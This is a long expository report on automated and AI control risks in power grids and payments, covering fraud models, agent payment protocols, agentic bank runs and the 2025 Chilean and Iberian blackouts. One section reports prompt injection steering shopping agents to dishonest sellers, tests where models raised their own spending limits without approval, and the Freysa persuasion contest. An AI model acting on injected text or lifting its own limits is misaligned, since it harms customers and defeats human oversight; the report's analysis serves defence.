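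x_(t+1) = (1 − N·a)·x_t

Four controllers that each correct 25% of a 100 MW imbalance remove it in one step. Ten such controllers correct 250 MW in total, which leaves an imbalance of 150 MW in the other direction. The next correction leaves 225 MW in the original direction, and the error continues to grow. The combination becomes unstable when N·a exceeds 2, where N is the number of controllers and a is the fraction each one corrects, even though each controller would pass a test on its own.

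Conventional software can have the same fault. In secondary control, grid operators prevent it by using the term B in the area control error to give each area its own share of the work. Learned controllers make coordination harder because their responses may change after retraining and one company may not know how another's controller behaves. If many owners buy the same model, their controllers may also all respond to a price or frequency signal at the same moment.

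In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) imagine a smart grid in which AI agents trade and manage electricity. In one scenario, trading agents copy one another, a behavior called herding, and make prices unstable. In another, agents keep prices high without explicitly agreeing to. Mixtures of different agents might also produce chaotic markets. Darius and colleagues call their method exploratory, and the scenarios do not record actual incidents or estimate how likely such incidents are.

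Home batteries could plausibly turn a market problem into a physical one. If 200,000 batteries each start charging at 5 kW when the price drops, they add 1 GW of demand. If the price then jumps and they all stop, the grid loses that demand within seconds. Random delays of a few minutes would spread out the change, but an owner who wants the lowest price has little reason to add them.

### Gartner's forecast and the record so far

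The advisory company Gartner (2026) predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. It argues that complex models are so hard to understand that even their developers cannot always predict the effect of a small change in settings. Its vice-president Wam Voster suggests that the cause might be a well-intentioned engineer, a faulty update script or a misplaced decimal. In Gartner's example, a predictive model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off customers across a region or country.

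A change to a learned model could plausibly cause a failure. Changes to conventional software disrupted payments at RBS in 2012 and TARGET2 in 2020, and changes to a learned model may be harder to test. Gartner therefore recommends that authorised operators be able to override systems that use such models.

However, the prediction is weak as a forecast. Gartner's announcement gives no probability, data or published model, and it does not define how large or long a shutdown must be to count. It also covers factories and other physical systems, not only power grids. Gartner uses the prediction to promote a longer report for its clients.

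The forecast covers the G20's 19 individual countries from 2026 to 2028, or about 57 country-years. If the risk were the same and independent in each country-year, an annual chance of about 1.2% per country would make at least one such shutdown more likely than not. A 90% chance of at least one would require an annual chance of about 4% per country. Nobody has a long enough record of AI in control rooms to say whether either figure is reasonable.

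Gartner's example also assumes that modern power networks rely on AI to balance generation and consumption in real time, which is more authority than the American operators describe. ERCOT's documented tools produce forecasts, and CAISO's assistant gives advice. Governors and automatic generation control can balance a grid with fixed formulas. A bad forecast could still leave an operator with too little reserve, but turning that shortage into a national shutdown would take more than one wrong setting.

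Gartner cites no case in which a learned model in a grid control loop has caused a blackout, equipment loss or death. ERCOT's list of obstacles to machine learning mentions none, and neither does Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's account of CAISO's pilot. Some people have claimed that AI contributed to the 2025 Iberian blackout, which ENTSO-E attributes to many interacting factors.

The lack of a named case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done or why. If a machine-learning forecast contributed to a blackout, investigators might find the shortage of reserves without discovering why the forecast was wrong. They could also record the dispatcher's decision as the cause if nobody had kept the AI recommendation that preceded it.

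In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water companies to list, within 60 days, every use of AI in their operations. According to Utility Dive, the commission was concerned about hallucinations, wrong settings, cyberattacks and models that fail under unfamiliar conditions. It also asked for the companies' policies and procedures, which it plans to compare with accepted standards for governing AI.

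## Machine learning and AI agents in payments since 2018

Banks give machine learning more direct authority than grid operators do. A fraud model can block a card payment before any employee sees it. Since 2025, card networks and technology companies have also let AI agents start payments for customers, so one model may now start a payment that another approves or blocks.

### How a fraud model decides

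Card issuers have used neural networks to score payments since the early 1990s. The model receives numbers describing the payment and the card's recent history, such as the amount, the type of shop, the country, the device used for an online order and the number of purchases in the past hour. The issuer's computers update much of this history between purchases, so there is little left to compute when a payment request arrives. Visa said in 2019 that its model weighed up to 500 characteristics of each payment in about a millisecond.

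A simple model adds up the warning signs and converts the total into a probability of fraud:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x describes one feature of the payment, each w is a weight that the model learned from past fraud, and b sets the starting point. In an invented example, b is −6.9, which gives a payment with no warning signs a 0.1% probability of fraud. A new device adds 2.0, a foreign shop 1.5 and an unusually large amount 1.8. A payment with all three has a total of −1.6 and a probability of about 17%. Neural networks and sets of decision trees can also learn combinations, for example that a foreign shop is suspicious only if the customer bought petrol in their home country an hour earlier.

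The issuer then has to turn that probability into a decision. If a fraud would cost it L and refusing a good payment would cost it C, refusal is the cheaper choice when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a wrong refusal costs the bank £10 in lost fees and telephone calls. For a £200 payment, the threshold is 10/210, or 4.8%, so the bank refuses a payment with a score of 17%, even though five out of six such payments are genuine. For a £20 payment, the threshold is 33%, so the bank approves a payment with the same score. The formula includes only the bank's costs. A customer who cannot buy medicine loses far more than £10, but this doesn't affect the threshold unless the bank chooses to count it.

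The card networks mostly publish figures for fraud they have stopped. Visa estimated in 2019 that its model helped banks prevent $25 billion of fraud a year, a figure that depends on assumptions about what would have happened to refused payments. In 2024 Mastercard said its initial modelling showed that a new model improved fraud detection by 20% on average and by up to 300% in some cases. A 300% improvement means catching four times as much fraud, which is possible only if the older model caught no more than a quarter of it. A bank cannot tell from these figures how well a model would serve its customers unless it also knows the older model's detection rate and how many legitimate payments the new one refuses.

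### Five good payments for every fraud

Fraud is rare, so even a small error rate on legitimate payments produces many false declines. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent. The first column below shows the results for a model that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate payments. The second column shows the results for the same model after a change in spending habits raises the share of legitimate payments it wrongly flags to 3%.

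| | False rate 0.5% | False rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds stopped | 900 | 900 |
| Good payments stopped | 4,995 | 29,970 |
| Good payments stopped per fraud | 5.6 | 33.3 |
| Share of all payments refused | 0.59% | 3.09% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.5% | 97.0% |

The bank's fraud losses are the same in both columns, so a manager who watches only those losses would see nothing wrong. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a program that approved every payment would be right 99.9% of the time and stop no fraud.

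The first coronavirus lockdowns in 2020 changed spending habits within weeks. People who had always bought groceries in shops began ordering them online, and spending on travel collapsed. In a Bank of England survey that year, about a third of banks reported that the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. The survey is good evidence that distribution shift affected working models at many banks at once. But it covered models for every purpose and did not count false declines, so it cannot confirm a jump in them as large as the one in the table.

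Banks learn about these mistakes slowly. A cardholder may take weeks to report a fraud, and a bank that refuses a good payment may never find out that it was good. If the bank later retrains the model on its own refusals, the model may repeat the same mistakes. To detect them, the bank can approve a small random sample of flagged payments and check how many turn out to be fraudulent. A 1% sample in the first column would contain about 59 payments, nine of them fraudulent. After the shift, it would contain about 309, still with nine frauds, so the fraud rate in the sample would fall from 15% to 3% and reveal the problem. At £100 per fraud, the test would cost about £900. A simpler alarm on the share of payments refused would respond sooner, because that share rises fivefold as soon as habits change.

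### Refused purchases and frozen benefits

Estimates of what false declines cost are rough. Javelin, a research company, estimated in 2015 that American issuers wrongly refused $118 billion of purchases a year, compared with $9 billion of actual card fraud. Shops lost less than the $118 billion, because many of those shoppers would have paid another way. The estimate also predates the newer models, so it does not show whether they have reduced false declines.

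Freezing an account does more harm than refusing a single payment because it cuts the customer off from all the money in the account. The best-documented case involved Bank of America, which ran the prepaid cards through which several American states paid unemployment benefits during the pandemic. As fraud against those benefits surged, the bank introduced an automated filter that froze accounts based on a simple set of warning flags. In 2022 two federal regulators fined the bank a total of $225 million and ordered it to compensate customers, after finding that it had unlawfully frozen accounts and made it difficult for people to get them unfrozen.

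The regulators described a set of flags rather than a learned model, so this was a failure of conventional software and the bank's procedures. A learned model could freeze the same accounts, and customers might find the decision harder to challenge because no single flag would explain it. In either case, how long the harm lasts depends on how quickly a person at the bank can review the freeze.

### When banks share a model

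Many banks buy fraud scores from a supplier instead of building their own models. A supplier that sees payments at hundreds of banks can recognise a criminal's method at one and warn the others, but its mistakes can also affect all of them.

A customer whose card is refused can usually try a second card from another bank. Suppose that each bank's model wrongly refuses 3% of a certain kind of purchase. If the two models make independent mistakes, both cards fail in 0.09% of cases. If both banks use the same model with the same data and thresholds, both cards could fail in 3% of cases. Each bank's own tests would show a 3% error rate either way, so only a comparison across banks would reveal that the second card no longer works as a backup.

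Regulators are only beginning to collect the information for such comparisons. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, examined how authorities monitor AI, particularly reliance on a few suppliers, and found that most were still at an early stage. An earlier survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that outside suppliers provided about a third of the AI applications in British financial firms. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the ECB, also raised concerns in November 2026 about reliance on a few suppliers for critical services. These sources do not measure how many banks would refuse the same legitimate payment on the same day.

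Sharing a model also makes probing it more useful to fraudsters, because what they learn at one bank may work at every other bank that uses it. Criminals with stolen card details commonly try small purchases to find out which cards still work, and they can learn a little from each approval or refusal about which purchases the model flags. They can then make later purchases look ordinary. Banks respond by looking for bursts of related attempts across many cards and by giving little explanation when they refuse a payment. Both defences also affect honest customers, who may share a network address with a fraudster and cannot find out why their card failed.

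In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called this contest "an arms race" (Garza, 2025, *Key Fed Member Says Financial Institutions Need to Understand Full Potential*). He also warned that the speed and automatic operation that make AI attractive in finance are themselves risks. Criminals adapt to fraud models, unlike the weather that power grid operators account for when they forecast demand.

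### How an agent gets permission to pay

An AI agent that makes payments must be able to prove what the customer has allowed. The main schemes do this with a mandate, a spending limit and a token.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, records a customer's permission in a mandate, protected by a digital signature that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. If the customer is present, they sign the exact basket and price. If they want the agent to buy something later, they sign the conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for no more than £120 before Friday. The bank can then receive evidence that an agent was involved and of what the customer agreed to.

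A token replaces the card number and works only under certain conditions. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, issue tokens for agents to use. That September, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released a protocol that can restrict a token to one seller, a maximum amount and a short period. A thief who copied such a token could do much less with it than with a card number.

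Whoever enforces the limit has to make a simple check before each payment:

a ≤ M − S and t ≤ T

where a is the amount, M is the most the agent may spend in total, S is what it has already spent, t is the time now and T is when permission expires. With a limit of £120 and £90 already spent, the check refuses a £40 payment. The arithmetic is trivial, but the program must update S before it handles the next request. If two £70 requests arrive together and both find that S is zero, both will pass, and the agent will spend £140. This is a race condition like the one that stopped FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003.

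Other schemes, such as the x402 protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, work without cards. A website states a price and the agent pays it in digital currency. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* reports that the analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million such payments by AI systems, mostly tiny sums for computing power or access to AI models. About 69,000 agents were recently active on x402, according to BTC-ECHO's *Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten*. A mistaken payment of this kind is harder to recover than a card payment because no issuer can reverse it.

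Consumer agents reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Meta launched Muse, which connects to bank accounts through the data company Plaid. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI could soon get you more interest on your money*, Muse can compare products and place an order, leaving the customer to approve only the final payment. It can also cancel services or switch to cheaper ones with the customer's approval.

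Banks still have to decide what to check when software acts for a customer. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) reports two industry leaders' view that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for such software. Christopher Waller, another Federal Reserve governor, discussed the problem in September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate* (2026), banks already had to verify that the person paying was allowed to pay. AI adds another layer, in which banks must establish who the customer is, which agent is acting, and whether the customer agreed to that particular payment.

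An agent that logs in with the customer's password provides none of that evidence. The spread of agents is also a distribution shift for fraud models, which were trained on people who type slowly and hesitate between pages. A model may block a legitimate agent as a suspected robot. If the bank retrains the model to accept robotic behaviour, it may also let criminals' programs through.

### Wrong purchases, hostile text and repeated orders

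An agent can misread an instruction without breaking any limit. A customer who asks for a cheap flight to San José may get a ticket to Costa Rica instead of California. If the fare is within the mandate, the signature is valid and the bank has no reason to refuse the payment. Requiring the customer to sign the final basket gives them a chance to notice the mistake, but customers who approve dozens of correct baskets may stop reading them.

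Prompt injection can have a similar effect, because the agent has to read product descriptions and reviews, where someone may have planted hostile text. The agent might then choose a worse product or pay a dishonest seller. A token that works at only one shop limits the damage if the hostile text leads the agent to send money elsewhere, but not if that shop wrote the text.

An AI agent can also repeat a payment by mistake. Suppose it orders £40 of groceries, the reply gets lost, and it tries again nine times. A limit of £50 per payment does not stop any of the ten orders, so the customer pays £400. A total limit of £100 stops the third order, so the customer pays £80. If every attempt carries the same order number, the shop can recognise the repeats and charge only £40. Conventional payment software has used such numbers for years, and they do not depend on the model's judgement.

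A spending limit gives much less protection if the agent can change it. BTC-ECHO reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten AI models with digital wallets and found that nine could raise their own spending limits without human approval. A bank or card network should therefore enforce the limit on its own computers, where the agent has no permission to edit it.

In 2025, Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which manipulation led some models to send all their payments to dishonest sellers, while another model resisted every attempt. The same year, the security company Guardio built a fake shop and asked an AI browser to buy a watch there. In some runs, the browser entered the saved card details and completed the purchase. Both tests showed that AI agents can be led to pay dishonest sellers, but the researchers chose the conditions, so the results are weak evidence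 of how often customers lose money this way.

The clearest recorded losses come from cryptocurrency and are small. In November 2024 the public competed to persuade an agent called Freysa to release a prize fund it had been instructed to protect, and one contestant won about $47,000. This was hardly a theft, since everyone taking part knew the rules. In March 2025 an intruder reached the control panel of another agent, aixbt, and made it send out cryptocurrency worth about $100,000. That was closer to the attack on Bangladesh Bank, because the intruder took over the controls without having to fool the model. Neither case involved a bank account or a card network.

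### Barr's argument about bank runs

A much larger danger would come from agents that correctly carry out their customers' wishes. A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw money because they fear the bank will fail. Banks lend out or invest most of what customers deposit, so even a sound bank can run short of money to pay them.

The argument reached a wide audience on 27 September 2026, when Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, asked whether an "agentic bank run" was coming. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* reports his reasoning. American current accounts pay an average of 0.1% interest, while some competitors pay 3.3% to 5%. Most customers don't move their money because it takes effort, which an agent could remove. If every household used one, banks could lose a large share of the cheap deposits that fund their loans.

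Sløk's scenario is mostly about cost. A Reuters analysis, summarised by Korea JoongAng Daily, estimated that moving $3.8 trillion of American savings into accounts paying 4% would add $79 billion a year to banks' interest bills and wipe out the net income of 32 of more than 500 banks. According to Dagens PS's *Storbankernas rädsla*, the consultancy McKinsey estimates that banks' profits from deposits would fall by at least 20% if 5% to 10% of the money in transaction accounts moved to better-paying alternatives. The money could move over years without anyone fearing for a bank's safety, and customers would gain much of what the banks lost.

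In *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, Barr (2026) added that AI agents could make bank runs faster. He spoke on 16 November at a conference in Milan, by then as an ordinary governor of the Federal Reserve. He argued that, until now, a customer had to order each transfer. Agents could detect a better rate or a sign of instability and move the money at once, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes" (quoted in Phillips, 2026). Banks would have too little time to find cash, and regulators too little time to intervene.

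Barr also reported that large banks were already finding agents that tried to act in customers' accounts when the bank could not verify the agent or the customer's consent. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) notes that he named no banks and gave no number of incidents. These reports show that agents are reaching bank accounts, but not that they moved deposits. Barr was giving his personal views and said he was optimistic about AI in the long term if people manage its risks.

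The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 gives the argument some support. Customers using phones and computers, not AI agents, withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning. A bank run can now happen without queues outside branches, but this bank had unusual customers, many of them technology companies that knew one another. About 94% of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit for American deposit insurance, so most of the money was at risk.

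### What limits, delays and different agents would change

The table shows what could happen to a hypothetical bank after a rumour that it is in trouble, and how much the outcome depends on the details. The bank has $100 billion of deposits, $30 billion of which agents control, and can raise $20 billion on the day.

| Situation | Money leaving | When the $20 billion runs out |
|---|---|---|
| People withdraw 25% of all deposits by hand over ten hours | $2.5 billion an hour | After 8 hours |
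| Every agent moves its full balance within ten minutes | $3 billion a minute | After 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| Agents may move a quarter of their starting balance each day | $7.5 billion a day | On the third day |
| One agent in five reacts to the rumour | $6 billion in total | It does not run out |
| Agents' transfers wait 24 hours | Nothing on the first day | On the second day, unless the bank finds more money |

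Limits and delays give the central bank time to lend, but they do not make a failing bank sound. They can also hold up a customer who needs to move a large sum quickly to buy a house, and an agent that accounts for a 24-hour wait may request a withdrawal earlier. Barr's proposed safeguards, which Infobae lists as strict authentication, explicit consent for each action and technical limits on what an agent can do, would also slow agents down. If a person really had to confirm every transfer, agents could not empty a bank in minutes while their owners slept, but they would also lose much of the convenience that Sløk's argument relies on.

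Many experts doubt that agents will soon control so much money. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) answered Sløk's version of the argument six weeks before Barr spoke, citing technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Dagens PS points out that today's assistants normally cannot open accounts or move money without special technical arrangements and permissions. According to PYMNTS, Plaid's announcement about Muse describes sharing account information with the agent but not moving money between banks. Andrew Coombs of Citi expects any change to be gradual because customers need to trust the agents and regulators will have a say. These are good reasons to think such a run is unlikely in the next few months, but they are weaker over the long term because companies are working to remove the technical hurdles and agents make depositors' inertia matter less.

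Analysts at Bank of America expect banks to reduce the risk by building their own AI tools, according to Mediafax's *IA ar putea da peste cap sistemul bancar*. JPMorgan Chase is already developing one that would move clients' money between current accounts and the bank's own higher-yielding investments. This could keep customers with the bank, although the bank would still earn less on their money.

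Deposit insurance is a stronger objection, at least for households. Realtid's *AI kan ge bankkunden makt över sparräntan* argues that a good agent must consider insurance, fees and withdrawal terms as well as the interest rate. Such an agent would have little reason to move $20,000 of insured savings out of a troubled bank. It might also make a run less likely by spreading a large balance across several banks so that insurance covered all of it. Businesses are more worrying because a payroll account can easily exceed the insured limit and a finance department may give its software more freedom to act.

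The outcome also depends on how much the agents differ. Agents with different suppliers, data and instructions might respond differently to a rumour, and some might move money into the bank to earn a higher rate. If most of them rely on the same model or news feed, one false report could prompt them all to withdraw money. Barr similarly warned that a flaw shared by a few AI models used by traders, or false data fed to those models, could disrupt a market. Nobody has published measurements of how similarly deposit-moving agents behave. There are still few of them, but a popular agent can spread quickly, as Muse did when it reached first place in Apple's App Store in ten days.

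## The Chilean and Iberian blackouts of 2025

Automatic devices helped turn local problems into national blackouts in Chile on 25 February 2025 and in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April. Power grids have relied for decades on such devices, which act before anyone can intervene. The main worry about AI agents and bank runs is that software will act just as fast. Official investigators traced both blackouts to conventional equipment, settings and operating rules, but a paper published in September 2026 presents the Iberian blackout as a failure of AI.

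### Two circuits that opened together in Chile

At 15:15:41 on 25 February, circuit breakers opened on both circuits of a 500 kV line carrying about 1,800 MW from northern Chile towards the centre. The grid coordinator's failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), found no short circuit on the line or elsewhere in the main grid. According to AméricaEconomía, the coordinator told the regulator that until moments earlier the grid "was operating in a stable manner".

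The relays that opened the breakers use a method called line differential protection. Relays at the two ends measure the current and compare their readings over a communication channel. In a healthy line, whatever enters at one end leaves at the other, so the difference is close to zero. A short circuit gives the current another way out, and the relays disconnect the line when the difference passes a limit. The comparison works only if both ends measure at the same instant. If their clocks disagree by a time τ, a healthy line carrying current I appears to have a difference of

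ΔI = 2I · sin(πfτ)

where f is the grid's frequency. At 50 Hz, a clock error of one millisecond produces a false difference of 31% of the current.

Each circuit had two sets of relays. A failed communications module had disabled the differential function in one set, while the other protected the line over a backup channel. Interchile, which owns the line, said the disabled relays acted unexpectedly while recovering their channel and resynchronising. A timing error would fit that description, but Interchile was still looking for the cause when the study came out in March 2025.

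Engineers install two sets of relays so that one will act if the other fails. But either set can open the breaker, so adding the second also makes an unwanted disconnection more likely. Suppose each set misses 1% of real faults and has a 0.1% chance of causing an unwanted disconnection in a given year. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault only 0.01% of the time, but the yearly chance of an unwanted disconnection doubles to 0.2%. A company that let either of two AI systems disconnect equipment would face the same trade-off.

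The N-1 rule covers the loss of one component, but this common-mode failure removed two circuits at once. Their power shifted to parallel 220 kV lines, where it swung back and forth for about a second until relays opened those lines too, splitting the grid into two electrical islands. The southern island had too little generation and collapsed in about five seconds because load shedding and the available power stations could not stop the fall in frequency. Automatic devices disconnected some of the excess generation in the northern island, which held for about four minutes until high voltage made power stations and customers disconnect one after another. By then the grid had lost all 11,066 MW of its demand.

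### Restoration and deaths in Chile

According to pv magazine (2025), the blackout affected 14 of Chile's 16 regions and more than 90% of the population, or about 17 million people. The government declared a state of emergency and a curfew. El Venezolano News reports that after more than seven hours, about half of those affected had power again, though not reliably. By the early hours of 26 February, 90% of homes had power again.

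Chilean press accounts of the coordinator's findings attribute part of the delay to control-room software. Transelec, a large transmission company, reportedly lost remote control of some of its equipment and had to send staff to substations to operate it. The software trouble in Chile came after the blackout, when operators needed to monitor and switch the grid to rebuild it, whereas the alarms in Ohio in 2003 failed while operators could still have prevented the blackout there. Neither fault involved a learned model, as far as the published accounts show.

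Hoy Día (2025) reports that hospitals and prisons kept running on emergency generators, so the greatest medical risk was to patients at home. According to press reports at the time, the health ministry knew of three people dependent on electrical equipment who had died during the outage. Proving that the outage caused a death requires evidence about the patient's equipment, battery and illness, as well as the time of death.

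The electricity regulator later brought charges against the coordinator's board and eight companies, the journalist Karen Peña reported. The coordinator had also commissioned a team of academics, led by Claudia Rahmann of the University of Chile, to do a separate study of how the failure spread.

### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the Iberian blackout. Engineers from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the blackout had not affected, led the panel. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists the members, who include regulators and staff of the Spanish and Portuguese operators. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026.

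The trouble began with oscillations, in which power swings back and forth between parts of a grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that the panel traced one to electronic converters in southern Spain. Another was a familiar slow swing across the continental grid. Operators in Spain and France calmed the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines within Spain, but these measures also raised the voltage. The table gives the sequence of events, based on ENTSO-E and Power Magazine.

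| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Oscillation at 0.63 Hz, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | Oscillation at 0.2 Hz across the continental grid |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises; large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
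| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects and the grid collapses |

The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the transformer near Granada disconnected. The amounts of power lost are less certain than the order of events. *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025), a presentation by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, gives about 700 MW for one group of losses and about 1,170 MW for another, while ENTSO-E gives 727 MW and 928 MW.

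### Why losing a power station can raise voltage

When a power station disconnects, frequency falls, but voltage can rise because it depends mostly on reactive power. Equipment that absorbs reactive power, measured in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr), lowers voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) notes that the plants behind the Granada transformer were producing 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr. When the transformer disconnected, the grid lost that absorption and voltage rose elsewhere.

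Voltage had already been rising because many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in constant proportion to output:

Q = P · tan(arccos φ)

Here P is the plant's output, Q is the reactive power it absorbs, and φ is the power factor. At a power factor of 0.98, Q is about 20% of P. The 500 MW drop in output after 12:32 therefore removed about 100 MVAr of absorption, even though those plants were still connected. A plant that adjusted Q to the voltage would have absorbed more as the voltage rose.

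Power lines add to the effect. A long high-voltage line supplies reactive power merely by being energised, and absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of the current it carries. Its net supply is

Q_line = Q_c − 3XI²

where Q_c is the amount it supplies when energised, X is its reactance in ohms, and I is the current in kiloamperes. Take a hypothetical 400 kV line with a Q_c of 120 MVAr and an X of 60 ohms. At 1 kiloampere it absorbs 180 MVAr and supplies 120, so on balance it absorbs 60 and lowers the voltage. If the current halves, it absorbs only 45 and therefore supplies a net 75 MVAr. Cutting exports and losing power stations both reduced the current on some Spanish lines.

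In this kind of cascade, each plant that disconnects raises the voltage at the plants that remain. The lines in Spain were carrying too little power to hold the voltage down, whereas the 2003 cascade spread mainly through overloaded lines.

### Controls that were slower than the relays

Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but most of it did not respond in time. Renewable plants with a fixed power factor could not respond to voltage changes. Several large conventional power stations reached their required reactive output less than 75% of the time. The rules did not say how quickly they had to respond and set no financial penalty for falling short.

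Operators also had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but had to switch them by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, shows that about 58% of this capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage. Albustami and Taha note that the final report concludes that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

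Narrow safety margins made the delay more dangerous. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times (the limit elsewhere in Europe was 420 kV), but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants had relays set to disconnect them at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some relays acted immediately.

The voltage on the control-room screen could also look safe when a relay was about to disconnect equipment. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the 400 kV grid there was at 417.9 kV, below even the stricter European limit. Relays often measure voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it can be further above normal than on the main grid. An AI system that received only the main-grid readings would have missed this difference too.

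A relay usually starts a timer when a plant's voltage reaches its limit, and disconnects the plant if voltage stays high until the timer expires. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) calculates how much reactive power the controls must absorb to bring voltage down before the timer expires. In one of its simulated grids, losing a block of demand immediately pushes a plant's voltage over its limit. The relay disconnects the plant after 0.16 seconds, and nine more plants follow. If other controls absorb an extra 48 MVAr, voltage falls far enough after 0.13 seconds and no plant disconnects. With relays that wait only 0.05 seconds, the fastest devices on that grid could not protect every plant even at their full 300 MVAr.

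Across 108 simulated events, the calculated actions prevented all 1,363 disconnections that otherwise occurred in the two seconds studied. The test grids had small margins by design, and the result depends on relay settings that a grid operator may not know. In the simulations, each relay's timer stopped as soon as voltage fell back below the limit. Some real relays keep counting until voltage falls a further 2%, which may be below its level before the fault, so the controls need to absorb much more.

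Faster control-room analysis would not have saved the grid in the final half-minute unless some device could also act on it in time. A warning at 12:20 might have helped. In an earlier paper, Albustami and Taha propose a tool to give such warnings, which uses circuit equations, without machine learning, to find which event could start a cascade. In a simulation of the Iberian mechanism, the tool identified the event that began the collapse. But Albustami and Taha designed it after reading the investigators' findings, so this is not evidence that a control room would have had the right tool in April 2025.

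Red Eléctrica (2026) said the panel's report confirmed its own finding that it had not failed and had followed the rules. Red Eléctrica operates the grid that collapsed, so it has an interest in that reading. ENTSO-E says the report does not assign liability.

### Why load shedding did not help

Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries, but both grids still collapsed. Load shedding responds to falling frequency, and in Spain frequency fell only after high voltage had disconnected many plants.

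Load shedding, or cutting off customers to protect the grid, can make high voltage worse. Many customers have motors that absorb reactive power, which helps keep voltage down. Disconnecting these customers removes that effect and also reduces the current on the lines that serve them, which pushes voltage up. If some of the disconnected circuits have rooftop solar panels, load shedding also removes generation that the grid needs. Albustami and Taha cite the final report's finding that voltages were too high in many places before and during the load shedding.

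In the panel's simulations, more inertia did not prevent the collapse, because the cascade of disconnections still pulled Spain and Portugal out of step with the rest of Europe. The panel recommended several measures, none of which requires AI: renewable plants should control voltage wherever possible, grid operators should switch reactors automatically, and emergency schemes should respond to fast changes in voltage.

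The Iberian blackout cut off 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, Digital Substation reports. Staff tried and failed to restart several regions from their own power stations, so they brought in power from neighbouring areas. Voice communication also broke down at some distribution companies and power stations. Portugal's grid was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's transmission grid at about 04:00. By 07:00 Spain was meeting 99.95% of its demand, according to the Spanish government presentation *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico*, by Comité 28-A.

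### Deaths and costs in Spain and Portugal

Press reports linked seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the blackout. Three were members of one family in Galicia, poisoned by carbon monoxide from a generator in their home. Others died in a fire started by a candle or after medical equipment lost power. Reporters and officials counted individual cases with a visible connection to the outage, so they almost certainly missed some deaths from illness.

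A count of excess deaths would reveal those deaths only if there were enough of them. Spain normally records about 1,150 deaths a day at that time of year, give or take about 34 by chance. Seven additional deaths would be undetectable, and an increase would start to stand out at around 70 in one day or 120 over three days. An excess-death estimate may also include the eight individual cases, so adding the two figures could count some people twice.

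Estimates of the economic cost are rougher still. Spain's main business association, CEOE, put the loss at about €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual economic output. The investment bank RBC estimated between €2.25 billion and €4.5 billion. Spain produces about €4.4 billion of goods and services on an average day, so CEOE's figure equals a little over a third of a day's output, and RBC's range equals between half a day and a full day. Both estimates appeared within days, before anyone could measure how much of the lost output companies later made up. They also leave out the value of the lives lost.

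### Cards, cash machines and phones

Large banks have backup generators for their computers, but most shops do not. Many shops could take only cash during the blackout, and cash machines without power could not dispense it. A few card terminals can accept payments offline while their batteries last.

CaixaBank, one of Spain's largest banks, estimated from its own transaction data that spending fell by about a third on the day of the blackout and online purchases fell by more than half. People whose trains had stopped or whose workplaces had closed would have spent less even with a working card, so these figures do not measure the share of payments that failed. Some people also made the same purchases later in the week, so shops' permanent losses were smaller than the drop on the day.

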